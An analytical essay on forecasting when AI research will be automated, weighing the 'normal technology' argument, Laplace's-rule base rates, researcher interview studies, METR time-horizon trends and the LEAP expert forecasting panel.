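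This argument is mostly about the economy and has little bearing on when AI systems will be able to do research. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's effects to be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They also think technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. Their example is an essay Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the world of 2026. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself to superintelligence within a few years. They say the essay's technical predictions were "eerily accurate" but its social ones mostly were not.

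The history of adoption also applies poorly to AI companies, because a company that builds a research agent is the first to use it. It doesn't have to find a buyer, retrain hospital staff or wait for a change in the law. In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept a similar exception for criminals, who can do harm with AI without the slow process of organizational adoption. An AI company has more to reorganize than a criminal does, but far less than a factory owner did in 1900.

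Narayanan and Kapoor also name several specific obstacles, which are bottleneck arguments and deserve a separate assessment.

One is that developers need feedback from real use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their essay, gives the example of self-driving cars, whose developers need field trials to collect data for the next version of the software. In one incident, Waymo cars crowded into a parking lot at night and kept honking at each other. Problems like this are hard to find without putting cars on the road, and safety limits how fast a company can do that. AI research has less of this problem, since an agent can run many experiments on the company's own computers and learn from the results. Feedback from real use still matters for research on how AI products behave with the public.

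Another obstacle is the gap between capability and reliability. A system may manage a task once but fail when asked to do it every day. Narayanan and Kapoor tried to measure this gap in a February 2026 paper. If they succeeded, others can check whether the gap is shrinking, so it is a better reason for doubt than a general memory of failures.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that AI researchers may be unusually bad at finding new paradigms, meaning fundamentally different approaches. This could delay automation for a long time if automation requires a new paradigm, but they would first have to show that it does. They write that the field faces many more fundamental research challenges than they had realized, though the guide doesn't list these challenges.

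They think the AI community is "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems. They also think it wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because some of the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the technology, and a better design can't remove them. This second view is about whether an intelligence explosion would happen, not when AI systems will do AI research.

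### Replies to the normal technology argument

Scott Alexander, another author of *AI 2027*, was surprised that the original essay hardly discussed self-improvement, which he considers central to the disagreement. His concern is understandable, because past technologies spread at the speed of human work and nobody has a historical example of a technology that does its own research and development. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they and Alexander disagree about which questions are important, and that the external obstacles they describe would remain either way. This is a reasonable answer about the economy, but it isn't enough to address when AI research will be automated, because they'd need an external obstacle that applies inside an AI company.

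oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, attacks the comparison with earlier technologies directly. She thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market of 2035. But she argues that they move from gradual effects, to continuity with past technologies, to the conclusion that AI is normal, and that this is a non sequitur. A slow start is compatible with a very unusual technology. Her point is a strong one against anyone who treats slow adoption as evidence about what AI will eventually be able to do.

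The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic argument, citing average growth, low unemployment and rising employment even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. He thinks AI is abnormal in a different way, because it develops new and dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect. Kapoor and Narayanan respond mainly by criticizing the government restrictions he favors in response to those abilities. Neither side offers much evidence about whether AI research will be automated. Unemployment, for example, could stay below 5% while an AI company automated a few thousand of its own jobs.

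### What the record implies by itself

Most people who appeal to past disappointments don't quantify the argument. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to do so. Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson (2021) applies the rule to AGI, which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost.

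The rule treats each year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success, and it starts by assuming that every value of that chance is equally likely. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). Counting from Dartmouth in 1956 gives 67 failed years by 2023, when the Expert Survey took place. The chance of failing again in the following year is then 68/69, in the year after that 69/70, and so on. When these fractions are multiplied, almost everything cancels:

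chance of success within m years = 1 − 68/(68 + m) = m/(68 + m)

The rule gives AGI a 7% chance of arriving by 2028, 26% by 2047 and 50% only by 2091. The survey's 50% date is earlier than that for HLMI (2047) and later for FAOL (2116). The comparison is rough, because both of the survey's definitions include physical work. Still, respondents gave HLMI about twice the chance by 2047 that the rule gives AGI, so as a group they can't have been relying only on the number of years since 1956 without success.

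That start date is also debatable. Davidson tries several, and the table shows the rule's results for three of them and for 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. All figures are as of 2023.

| Start of the count | Reason for starting there | Chance by 2047 | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | Industrial revolution | 10% | 2247 |
| 1956 | Dartmouth workshop | 26% | 2091 |
| 2000 | Enough computing power to run a human brain becomes affordable | 50% | 2047 |
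| 2017 | Transformer | 77% | 2030 |

A skeptic who starts counting in 1956 and an enthusiast who starts in 2017 can use the same rule and get dates 61 years apart. The rule offers no way to choose between the start dates, so they have to decide when people first had a serious chance of building AGI. That requires a judgment about the technology, which base-rate caution was supposed to make unnecessary.

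Another reason Davidson rejects the simple rule is that it gives a 50% chance of success on the first attempt. This implies that the researchers at Dartmouth had even odds of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. He instead bases the first year's chance on other ambitious technologies that serious scientists were trying to build, and favors values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. With 1 in 300 and a start in 1956, the formula becomes m/(366 + m). The chance by 2047 falls to 6%, and it does not reach 50% until 2389.

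With that assumption, 64 years of failure reduce the chance of building AGI in the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, or by less than a fifth. Almost all the pessimism comes from assuming at the outset that AGI would be very hard to build. Davidson also concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against building it by 2036.

Counting years also gives a year of work by a few dozen researchers in the 1950s the same weight as a year of work by a worldwide industry. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8% when he counts growth in the number of researchers instead, and to 15% when he counts growth in computing power. His combined estimate is about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

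*Grokking semi-informative priors*, Epoch AI's guide to Davidson's framework, describes the framework's central assumption as a constant probability of success in each trial. A commenter on the forum version, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objected that AGI research has no clear "first trial" and called the method useless. Davidson admits that assuming a constant probability is unrealistic, but he argues that his inputs, not this assumption, drive the results. If so, the method is mainly useful for making a cautious person state those inputs.

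### When the record should count

The rule leaves out all evidence about present systems. Davidson lists this as a weakness and says that some people consider such evidence the most important. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. With today's systems, the omission could just as easily make the forecasts too low.

Bayes' theorem shows how to combine the record with new evidence. In 2026, the simple rule with a 1956 start gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, or odds of 10 to 71. Suppose a new system performs well on a test, and this result is ten times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. The odds then become 100 to 71, a 58% chance. If the result is only twice as likely, the odds become 20 to 71, a 22% chance.

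Past disappointments are most useful for choosing between the ten and the two. If impressive demonstrations have often come before failures, another impressive demonstration is weak evidence. A self-driving car, for example, can drive on ordinary streets without trouble for years before it meets a situation it can't handle. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. The requests piled up, and the waiting cars helped to block intersections. A company's demonstration of a research agent on a few chosen problems may hide similar weaknesses, perhaps even from the company.

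Past disappointments are weaker evidence against a prediction when somebody has tested for what went wrong before. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, that Google hadn't released the code or the logs, and that it hadn't reported any check for copying from public code. They still concluded that the experiment added to growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. This is a better way to be cautious than dismissing the announcement, because Google could answer each objection by publishing more information.

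Some people think the evidence from present systems already outweighs the record of past disappointments. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) writes that he now believes "AI research will be end-to-end automated" in the present era, a view he holds reluctantly because its implications are so large. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in AI's success, but he gives reasons that others can check. The Decoder reported that he put the chance of an AI system building its successor without human involvement at roughly 60% by the end of 2028. Laplace's rule, counted from 1956, gives AGI only about a 3% chance of arriving by 2028. A gap that large requires very strong evidence, and a critic can reasonably ask whether Clark's evidence includes tests of the whole job or only of its parts.

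A person who relies on the rule alone could never accept such evidence. Each year without AGI moves the 50% date two years later, whether or not AI systems improved that year. The date is 2091 when calculated in 2023 and 2097 when calculated in 2026. Even if AI systems came to do 99% of an AI researcher's work, the date would keep moving later until the year they did the rest.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this position when they write that a new breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their views. They mean their views on economic effects, and they do name evidence that would test those views. They are expanding the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, their project for evaluating AI agents, to detect when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They say that agents becoming that capable would be a much stronger challenge to their claims about obstacles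 outside the technology.

Someone who prefers base rates could get a more informative one than the number of years without AGI by collecting narrower predictions, such as the date when an agent will reproduce a published study, and counting how many came true on time. Most respondents to AAAI's questions on hype wanted a public repository of this kind. (AAAI gives the total as 59%, although the figures for "agree" and "strongly agree" add up to 69%.) It would need to include skeptics' predictions as well as companies', because a list of broken promises alone would leave out what AI did earlier than expected.

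## Interviews in 2025: the reasons academics and lab researchers gave

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues held 25 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. They asked participants whether they saw a clear path to automating AI research, what might hold it back and, often, what evidence would change their minds. These interviews are the most direct source on researchers' reasons, although only nine of the participants were academics.

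About one in seven of the people invited took part. Recruitment through papers, workshops and recommendations favored people who already found the topic interesting. Researchers who think automation is too remote to spend an hour discussing probably stayed away, so the sample may understate how much doubt there is.

Severin Field read the transcripts and devised the categories for what people said, and nobody else repeated the work to check it. For positions that needed a single label, such as whether a participant saw a clear path, Anthropic's model Claude labeled each transcript separately and could answer "unsure". There were nine academics and seven current employees of frontier companies, so misreading one or two transcripts would noticeably change a comparison between the groups.

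*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 12 of the 21 participants who clearly addressed the question expected scaling to continue until AI systems could match the labor of human AI researchers. Most of the researchers at frontier companies saw a clear path. The academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles.

### What might hold progress back

Constraints came up in 16 of the interviews. Computing power was the most common, with 11 mentions, and data came up in five. These figures count mentions, not how many people expected a constraint to delay automation. Some of the 11 considered computing power an engineering problem that more investment would solve, while others saw a physical limit on explosive growth. Field and colleagues also don't divide the counts by employer, so the counts don't show whether academics worry about computing power more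 than company researchers do.

The ten-week project showed that a shortage of computing power limits what automation would achieve more than it delays automation. Much of the skepticism in these interviews is probably also about what automation would achieve more than when it will arrive. Participants in 16 interviews doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, but only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

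Participant 1, at a frontier company, said that a model must be able to judge its own answers, at least well enough to rank them, before systems can improve without much human help. Developers can then train the next version on the better answers without paying people to grade them, and if that version is also a better judge, they can repeat the process. If the model can't rank its answers well enough, each round would teach it its own mistakes. Participant 1 said that models had failed at this kind of judgment until fairly recently, and that human time would stop being a constraint once they succeeded.

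Skeptics thought that such a process would get stuck. Someone who climbs in fog by always stepping upward will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if a mountain is a mile away. A model that improves itself in small steps could likewise reach a design that no small change improves, even though a very different design would be much better. Moving to the better design would take a breakthrough. Field writes that the need for such a breakthrough was the most common reason for skepticism about near-term self-improvement. Different participants thought it was needed in memory, creativity, taste or the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

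### Having ideas and recognizing good ones

In 15 interviews, both optimists and skeptics distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Participant 24, a forecasting researcher, divided AI research into choosing experiments, which takes research taste, and implementing them.

Many participants said AI systems lack creativity, while two said they lack validation. The remedy depends on which is missing. Running a system a thousand times won't help if it never produces a good idea, but if one idea in a thousand is good, the lab needs a way to find it.

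Suppose one idea in 1,000 is good and an experiment can show whether an idea is good. A lab with no taste would run about 1,000 experiments for each success. If it first screened ideas with a judge that approved 90% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones, it would need about 112. If the judge approved only 1% of bad ideas, the lab would need about 12. A lab with many chips can therefore manage with less taste, provided that each experiment takes little compute and gives a clear result.

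Participant 17, the PhD student who said that valuable ideas are rare exceptions, doubted that anyone gets such a clear answer. The student thought that nobody can predict which ideas will shift the paradigm, and that current language models lack the deeper intelligence such ideas require. This is the fullest bottleneck argument that Field and colleagues quote from an academic, so the four questions are worth applying to it.

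Participant 17 names recognizing exceptional ideas as an obstacle, but the explanation of why present methods won't remove it is only partly convincing. A language model does favor what is typical in its data, as the student argued, but it also learns something about rare text, and reinforcement learning rewards an answer for succeeding, however unusual it is. Field gives a better explanation, which is that research ideas have no answer key. A program can check a proof in seconds, but researchers may need years to find out whether a research direction was important, so developers have little to train a model on.

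The argument is weakest on why AI research needs the missing ability. Participant 17 said that human experts with decades of experience also struggle to evaluate ideas. If so, an AI system could match most researchers without being good at evaluating ideas. A skeptic could reply that the field depends on a few people who have exceptional ideas, and that a system without such ideas would produce thousands of competent papers while progress slowed. But this is mainly a reason to expect disappointing results from automation, and it doesn't show that AI systems will be unable to do what most AI researchers do now.

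Participant 17 answered the last question better than most, naming two observations. One was an AI system proposing a new approach to post-training, which refines a model after its initial training, and confirming that it works on models with 30 billion parameters. The other was an AI system finding ways to make pre-training, the initial stage, significantly more efficient. The student expected this within one or two years, so by autumn 2027 at the latest. The academic with the most developed argument for doubt therefore expected AI to contribute substantially to AI research quite soon. These views are compatible because a method can save a lot of computing power without being a paradigm shift.

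Participant 13, the professor who saw no obstacle to automation and pictured it as a huge search, was thinking of a different kind of research. Such a search works when someone can list the options and measure how well each performs. It would not by itself produce an option nobody had thought to list. Participants 13 and 17 might therefore agree about what machines can do but disagree about how much of AI research is search.

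Field and colleagues quote no other academic explaining an obstacle at similar length. Their finding that academics more often saw fundamental obstacles is based on labels given to whole interviews, and readers can see very few of the arguments behind those labels.

### Whether company researchers see the same obstacles

Two earlier interview studies suggest that researchers in different jobs name much the same obstacles. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight people on behalf of Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. Three worked or had recently worked at large industry labs, two worked on open-source models, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. The table shows the limitations they raised and, for each one, how many of the people who raised it expected it to become much less serious within five years.

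| Limitation of AI systems | Raised by | Expected it to improve substantially |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4 | 2 |
| Open-ended planning | 4 | 2 |
| Reasoning over long contexts | 3 | 1 |
| Deep reasoning | 2 | 0 |
| Novelty | 2 | 0 |

Only eight people participated, but their answers fit the later interviews. None of those who raised deep reasoning or novelty, the items closest to research taste, expected much improvement. All eight thought automation over the next five years would concentrate on tasks such as coding and debugging, and none expected it to focus on forming hypotheses or analyzing results.

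The researchers disagreed much more about how far automation would go. Two expected agents to carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest help. Owen concludes that researchers have very different intuitions about when the hard problems will be solved, but mostly agree on what those problems are.

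The participants disagreed partly about research itself, not just about AI. Owen described two test tasks to them: replacing part of a model's design and measuring the effect, and fixing an error in machine learning code. Six of the eight thought that a system able to do one or both would substantially change their work, perhaps automating half their hours or more. The two pessimists expected less change. One participant argued that researchers need to write new code themselves, because they come to understand the experiment, and can later find out what went wrong, by making each decision. Someone who believes this could accept forecasts that AI will become very good at coding and still expect little benefit from it.

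Company researchers also disagree with each other about the value of taste. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast, providing 900 times as much labor. The scenario assumes automation, so the answers show which obstacles the five thought would remain, but they can't explain why anyone would expect automation to come late.

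Most of the researchers interviewed cited the time experiments take to run. They guessed that AI progress would speed up 2 to 20 times. One at the low end thought ten years of progress would take four or five years, and one at the high end thought 60 years of progress would take three.

Their guesses about better experiment design varied just as widely. One researcher thought it would speed up experiments by 10–15%, and two others gave ranges starting at a doubling. One skeptic argued that people are already good at choosing experiments, and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can become. Another researcher thought that the value of experiments follows a power law, so a few are worth far more than the rest, and that abundant AI labor might find more of those few. Participant 17 started from nearly the same premise, that good ideas are rare, but came to the opposite conclusion.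 That rarity gives AI an advantage only if AI can recognize a good idea.

Forethought warns that the five interviewees came from the interviewers' own networks and probably represent people who expect fairly fast progress. Even so, the three studies together make it unlikely that academics doubt automation because they have noticed an obstacle that company researchers missed. Field describes the remaining disagreement as whether paradigm-shifting ideas differ in degree or in kind from what models already do. If they differ only in degree, models that keep improving should eventually produce them.

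### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

Several participants relied on METR's time horizon for that trend. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure in March 2025. Because it counts human time, a horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the AI system works for two hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation:

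1. Time people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software.
2. Run the AI system about eight times on each task and record how often it succeeds.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic one, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a system with a horizon of 16 hours and, for simplicity, a b of 1. Its chance of success is 20% on a 64-hour task and 80% on a 4-hour task. To reach 95%, the task must take a person no more than about 51 minutes.

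In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to headlines about the 50% time horizon because succeeding half the time is a low bar and METR publishes no results for 95% or 99% success. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, does give an 80% horizon, which is much shorter but has grown in a similar way. Marcus's objection is a good answer to anyone who thinks a 16-hour horizon means a machine can take over two days of someone's work. It is a weaker objection to the trend, since a steady rise at both success rates suggests that reliability is improving too.

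The measure also has an upper limit, because METR can find where success falls to 50% only if it has tasks that the system usually fails. By early 2026, it was running out of such tasks for the best systems. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. METR's estimate was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. By May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had reached about 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considered its measurements unreliable.

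The trend behind these figures also needs careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A system that can do the 3-minute tasks can therefore do many of the 30-minute ones, so its horizon grows tenfold with little gain in ability. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase but takes far more improvement.

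Much of the early growth happened on this easy stretch. According to Lee's figures, the horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. But growth didn't slow down afterwards. The horizon increased 18-fold over the next 14 months, to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, doubling about every three and a half months. Using the ends of the confidence interval gives a doubling time of two to five months. The four months that Participant 1 assumed in 2025 falls within that range, so Fithian's correction does little to support the case for late automation.

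The choice of tasks is a more serious limitation for judging whether research will be automated. Witkin stresses in *Against the METR graph* that a program scores every task, and METR acknowledged that this leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments. The horizon therefore measures implementation much better than research taste, and it could rise to 1,000 hours without refuting Participant 17's view.

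In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on the abilities that matter for AI research. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

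### The milestones a year later

The participants' milestones can now be compared with what happened in the following year.

| Milestone | Named by | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A 40-hour time horizon | Participant 1, frontier company | Close or already passed |
| 10,000 lines of code, all correct | Participant 12, professor | Much longer programs exist, but may contain errors |
| Tenfold uplift to AI researchers | Participant 25, nonprofit | Claimed by staff at Anthropic, not visible in the pace of progress |
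| Significantly more efficient pre-training, found by AI | Participant 17, PhD student | Small gains in a public test |
| Judging research ideas in an unfamiliar area | Participant 21, large technology company | Weak results on related tasks |
| The most advanced systems used mainly inside companies | Participant 24, forecasting researcher | Partly met at Anthropic |

Participant 1 thought a 40-hour horizon was perhaps five doublings away, but it was probably closer. GPT-5, released in the month the interviews began, already had a horizon of about three hours, a little under four doublings short of 40. At the rate Participant 1 assumed, those doublings would take 15 months, until November 2026. Mythos's 16 hours in May fits that schedule well. However, Participant 1 already believed that automation was on its way, so reaching 40 hours would confirm that forecast but would not answer the objections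 of researchers who doubt it.

Participant 12's milestone is harder to meet than it looks, because all 10,000 lines must be correct. A programmer who makes errors at random must average no more than one in about 14,400 lines to have even a 50% chance of meeting it. Google's experiment with an operating system suggested that AI agents can now write far more than 10,000 lines, but a program can run well enough to impress people and still contain many mistakes. Programs by human experts contain bugs too, and most AI researchers have never met this standard, so research doesn't require it.

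The evidence on a tenfold uplift comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. But Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising only about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR put the overall speedup at 1.3 to 3 times, and that its best guess was that about 80% of this came from AI.

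The employees may have overestimated their gains, since the figure comes from interviews and informal polls. Both numbers could also be roughly right. In the ten-week project, making labor 12 times faster would make research only 2.2 times faster, because the experiments would still take four weeks. METR said it had seen no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders therefore can't check the part of the investigation most relevant to the academics' arguments.

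Even the lower figures cast some doubt on the estimates of some earlier skeptics. One of Owen's participants said in 2024 that assistants of the kind then available could improve productivity by 20–50% at most, and called that optimistic. Two years later, METR's central estimate is above this range, although its lower limit of 1.3 is within it. But people at Anthropic still directed the research and mostly used AI as an assistant, so the speedup isn't yet the automation that the surveys asked about.

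Progress towards Participant 17's milestone has been slower. METR tested AI agents on a public contest in which volunteers try to train a language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people had made 82 improvements since May 2024, which together made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4.4% each. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the March 2026 record. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle be used, but many weren't very original.

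These gains fall well short of "significant margins". However, the models started from a program that people had already improved many times, and companies have since released stronger models. Participant 17's deadline is also still up to a year away.

METR's tests of evaluation design and philosophical argument are only loosely related to Participant 21's milestone, and experiments in which models judge actual research proposals are better evidence. But METR's tests do suggest that models' abilities remain uneven. Participant 23, a start-up founder, expected rapid acceleration to become more likely as models became less "spiky" (brilliant at some things and poor at others). By that standard, the gap between coding and judgment in the systems of 2026 is still a reason for doubt.

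Some milestones were poor tests from the start. Field lists top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a milestone that AI systems have passed since the interviews, but Participant 1 already cited that result in his interview. He also mentioned Sakana, a company whose "AI Scientist" has produced peer-reviewed workshop papers. Such papers are evidence that a machine can complete a research cycle, but workshops usually accept less finished work than the main conferences do, so a workshop paper isn't the kind of paper the Expert Survey's respondents had in mind when they predicted when AI would produce one.

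### Why each side might believe what it does

Besides obstacles to automation, participants attributed the disagreement to academic culture, which they said encourages skepticism, partly because peer review rewards criticism. Participant 13 described the attitude as "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." This professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, so the culture doesn't make every academic skeptical of automation.

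Ridicule is another pressure. Participant 18, a PhD student, said that academics who talk about an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although people in Silicon Valley discuss it freely. Participant 7, who works at a frontier company, thought that academics avoid the subject because they fear losing funding, but no academic confirms this in the published quotations. Attitudes also vary by country. Participant 12, who is based in China, reported widespread disbelief there and described Chinese AI companies as more interested in products that make money.

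The more skeptical participants explained the companies' optimism by pointing out that companies need investors and so have reasons to exaggerate. Participants at the companies said that people who already believe in the technology often leave academia to join them. The need for investors does not easily explain an open statement, described by Field, in which 1,224 employees of frontier companies warned that their employers "could be close to automating AI research" and asked the US government to support tools for slowing it down. Although such a warning can also advertise the technology, a request for limits seems unlikely to attract investors.

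Self-selection could create a large gap between academics and lab researchers without anyone exaggerating. Suppose 1,000 new PhDs have all seen the same evidence, and 300 of them expect early automation while 700 don't. If half of the believers and a tenth of the doubters join frontier companies, believers will make up 68% of the recruits and only 19% of the rest. The two groups would appear to disagree sharply even though nobody had learned anything new or changed their mind.

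Culture and money can explain why people hold these beliefs, but they don't show who is right. A student who doubts automation because their professor would otherwise laugh at them could still have a sound argument about rare ideas, and an engineer with valuable shares in an AI company could still be right about the doubling time. Anyone who dismisses the academics' arguments because of their culture would also have to dismiss the companies' arguments because of their money.

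How people came to hold a view affects how strong their agreement is as evidence. Agreement among nine academics would be fairly good evidence if they reached the view independently, but it may be little better than one opinion if they share the view because people in their field expect it of them. The same applies to agreement inside the companies, where participants said that leaders bring up recursive improvement themselves and encourage staff to discuss it.

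One of the explanations may justify the frontier company researchers' view as well as explain what caused it. They said that they had watched systems improve from the inside, and people who see more data can have better grounds for a forecast. METR's investigation supports them. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic had trained three internal models that were stronger than anything the public could use. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress had not changed, but that the internal models rule this out. An academic estimating the pace from published results would have missed the most recent progress. That is a good reason to give the companies' estimates of speed more weight than outsiders' estimates. It has much less bearing on whether a model can recognize an exceptional idea, since Anthropic's employees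 have no correct answers to check that against either.

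## A forecasting panel that writes down its reasons

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. This roughly monthly survey of five or six questions collects both dates and reasons from the same people. The Expert Survey had no reasons to go with its dates, and the 2025 interviews had no comparable dates. LEAP members explain each forecast in writing, so anyone can later compare the explanations with what happened.

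### Who answers, and how

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Forty-one of the computer scientists are professors, and they make up about 12% of all the experts. The institute also surveys about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

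Employees of leading AI companies made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about the risks of AI, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this, and their results hardly changed. But weighting can't show whether the company employees who answered think like those who didn't.

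The institute pays experts about $167 per survey and gives prizes for accurate forecasts and for good rationales. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, and the average rationale is 92 words, which is enough to name an obstacle but rarely enough to explain why present methods can't remove it. A rationale written partly to win a prize may also differ from the reasoning behind the forecast.

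For each question, the institute summarizes the panelists' arguments for high and low forecasts. It says "many" or "a few" people made an argument instead of giving counts, and it doesn't break the reasons down by affiliation. A few writers identify themselves as, for example, a mathematician or a roboticist, but otherwise readers can't tell which reasons came from academics.

The forecasts hardly differ between the four groups of experts. Murphy and colleagues compared pairs of groups 408 times and found 32 statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 20. Computer scientists were not noticeably more doubtful than people in industry. In Field and colleagues' interviews, however, academics were more divided than frontier-company researchers about whether there was a clear path to automation. These findings could both be right, because only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry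 members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and groups of about 70 people are too small to reveal modest differences.

Individuals disagree much more than groups do, and they are also unsure of their own forecasts. In LEAP, disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the total variation, and experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts accounts for 49%. A nearly identical split would arise if one expert's forecast centered on 20% and another's on 60%, each with a standard deviation of 20 points. The variance within each forecast would be 400, and the variance between their centers would also be 400, since each lies 20 points from the average of 40%.

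### The questions closest to AI research

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports on a survey from November and December 2025. The institute designed the survey to examine the idea that AI-driven improvements in AI could lead to an explosion of capabilities. The questions in the post cover coding, hiring, company valuations and data centers, but none is about when AI systems will do an AI researcher's job.

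The closest question is about the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, while a quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030. The post gives no reasons for these forecasts. Short posts can also mislead. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complained that the institute's post on a later survey left out nuance from the full report.

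The institute has also worked with METR on a pilot survey about the automation of AI research, but only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters took part. The participants predicted how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions (METR, 2025), so their answers concern the effects of automation more than its timing.

In summer 2025, the panel answered a broader question about the speed of AI progress that mentions research directly. In its "rapid" scenario for the end of 2030, AI does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer, writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and develops cures for cancer. The average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and a "slow" scenario 28%, which leaves 49% for "moderate" progress.

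These percentages are hard to interpret. Murphy and colleagues present them as chances, but panelists were asked to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 25% for rapid. The rapid scenario also combines very different achievements. A panelist who expects AI to automate AI research by 2030 but not to cure cancer might reasonably choose "moderate".

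### Obstacles, records and trends

The Forecasting Research Institute published fuller accounts of the reasons behind the forecasts in its earlier surveys. *Wave 2* (2025), which reports answers from 277 experts, includes a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems, of which people have solved one since the prize began in 2000. The median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. The middle half of the forecasts for 2040 ranged from 30% to 81%.

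The institute groups the arguments for low forecasts on this question under seven headings. Three cover specific obstacles, two cover definitions or measurement, one covers base rates, and one covers distrust of a claim by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company was close to solving a problem. The report doesn't give the number of people who made each argument. The table gives examples from this question and from one about FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

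| Kind of reason | Given for low forecasts | Given for high forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Named obstacle | Current models match patterns and can't form new concepts | Better versions of current models will be enough, especially with proof-checking tools |
| Base rate | People have solved one problem out of seven in 25 years | Mostly no reply, or AI changes the situation |
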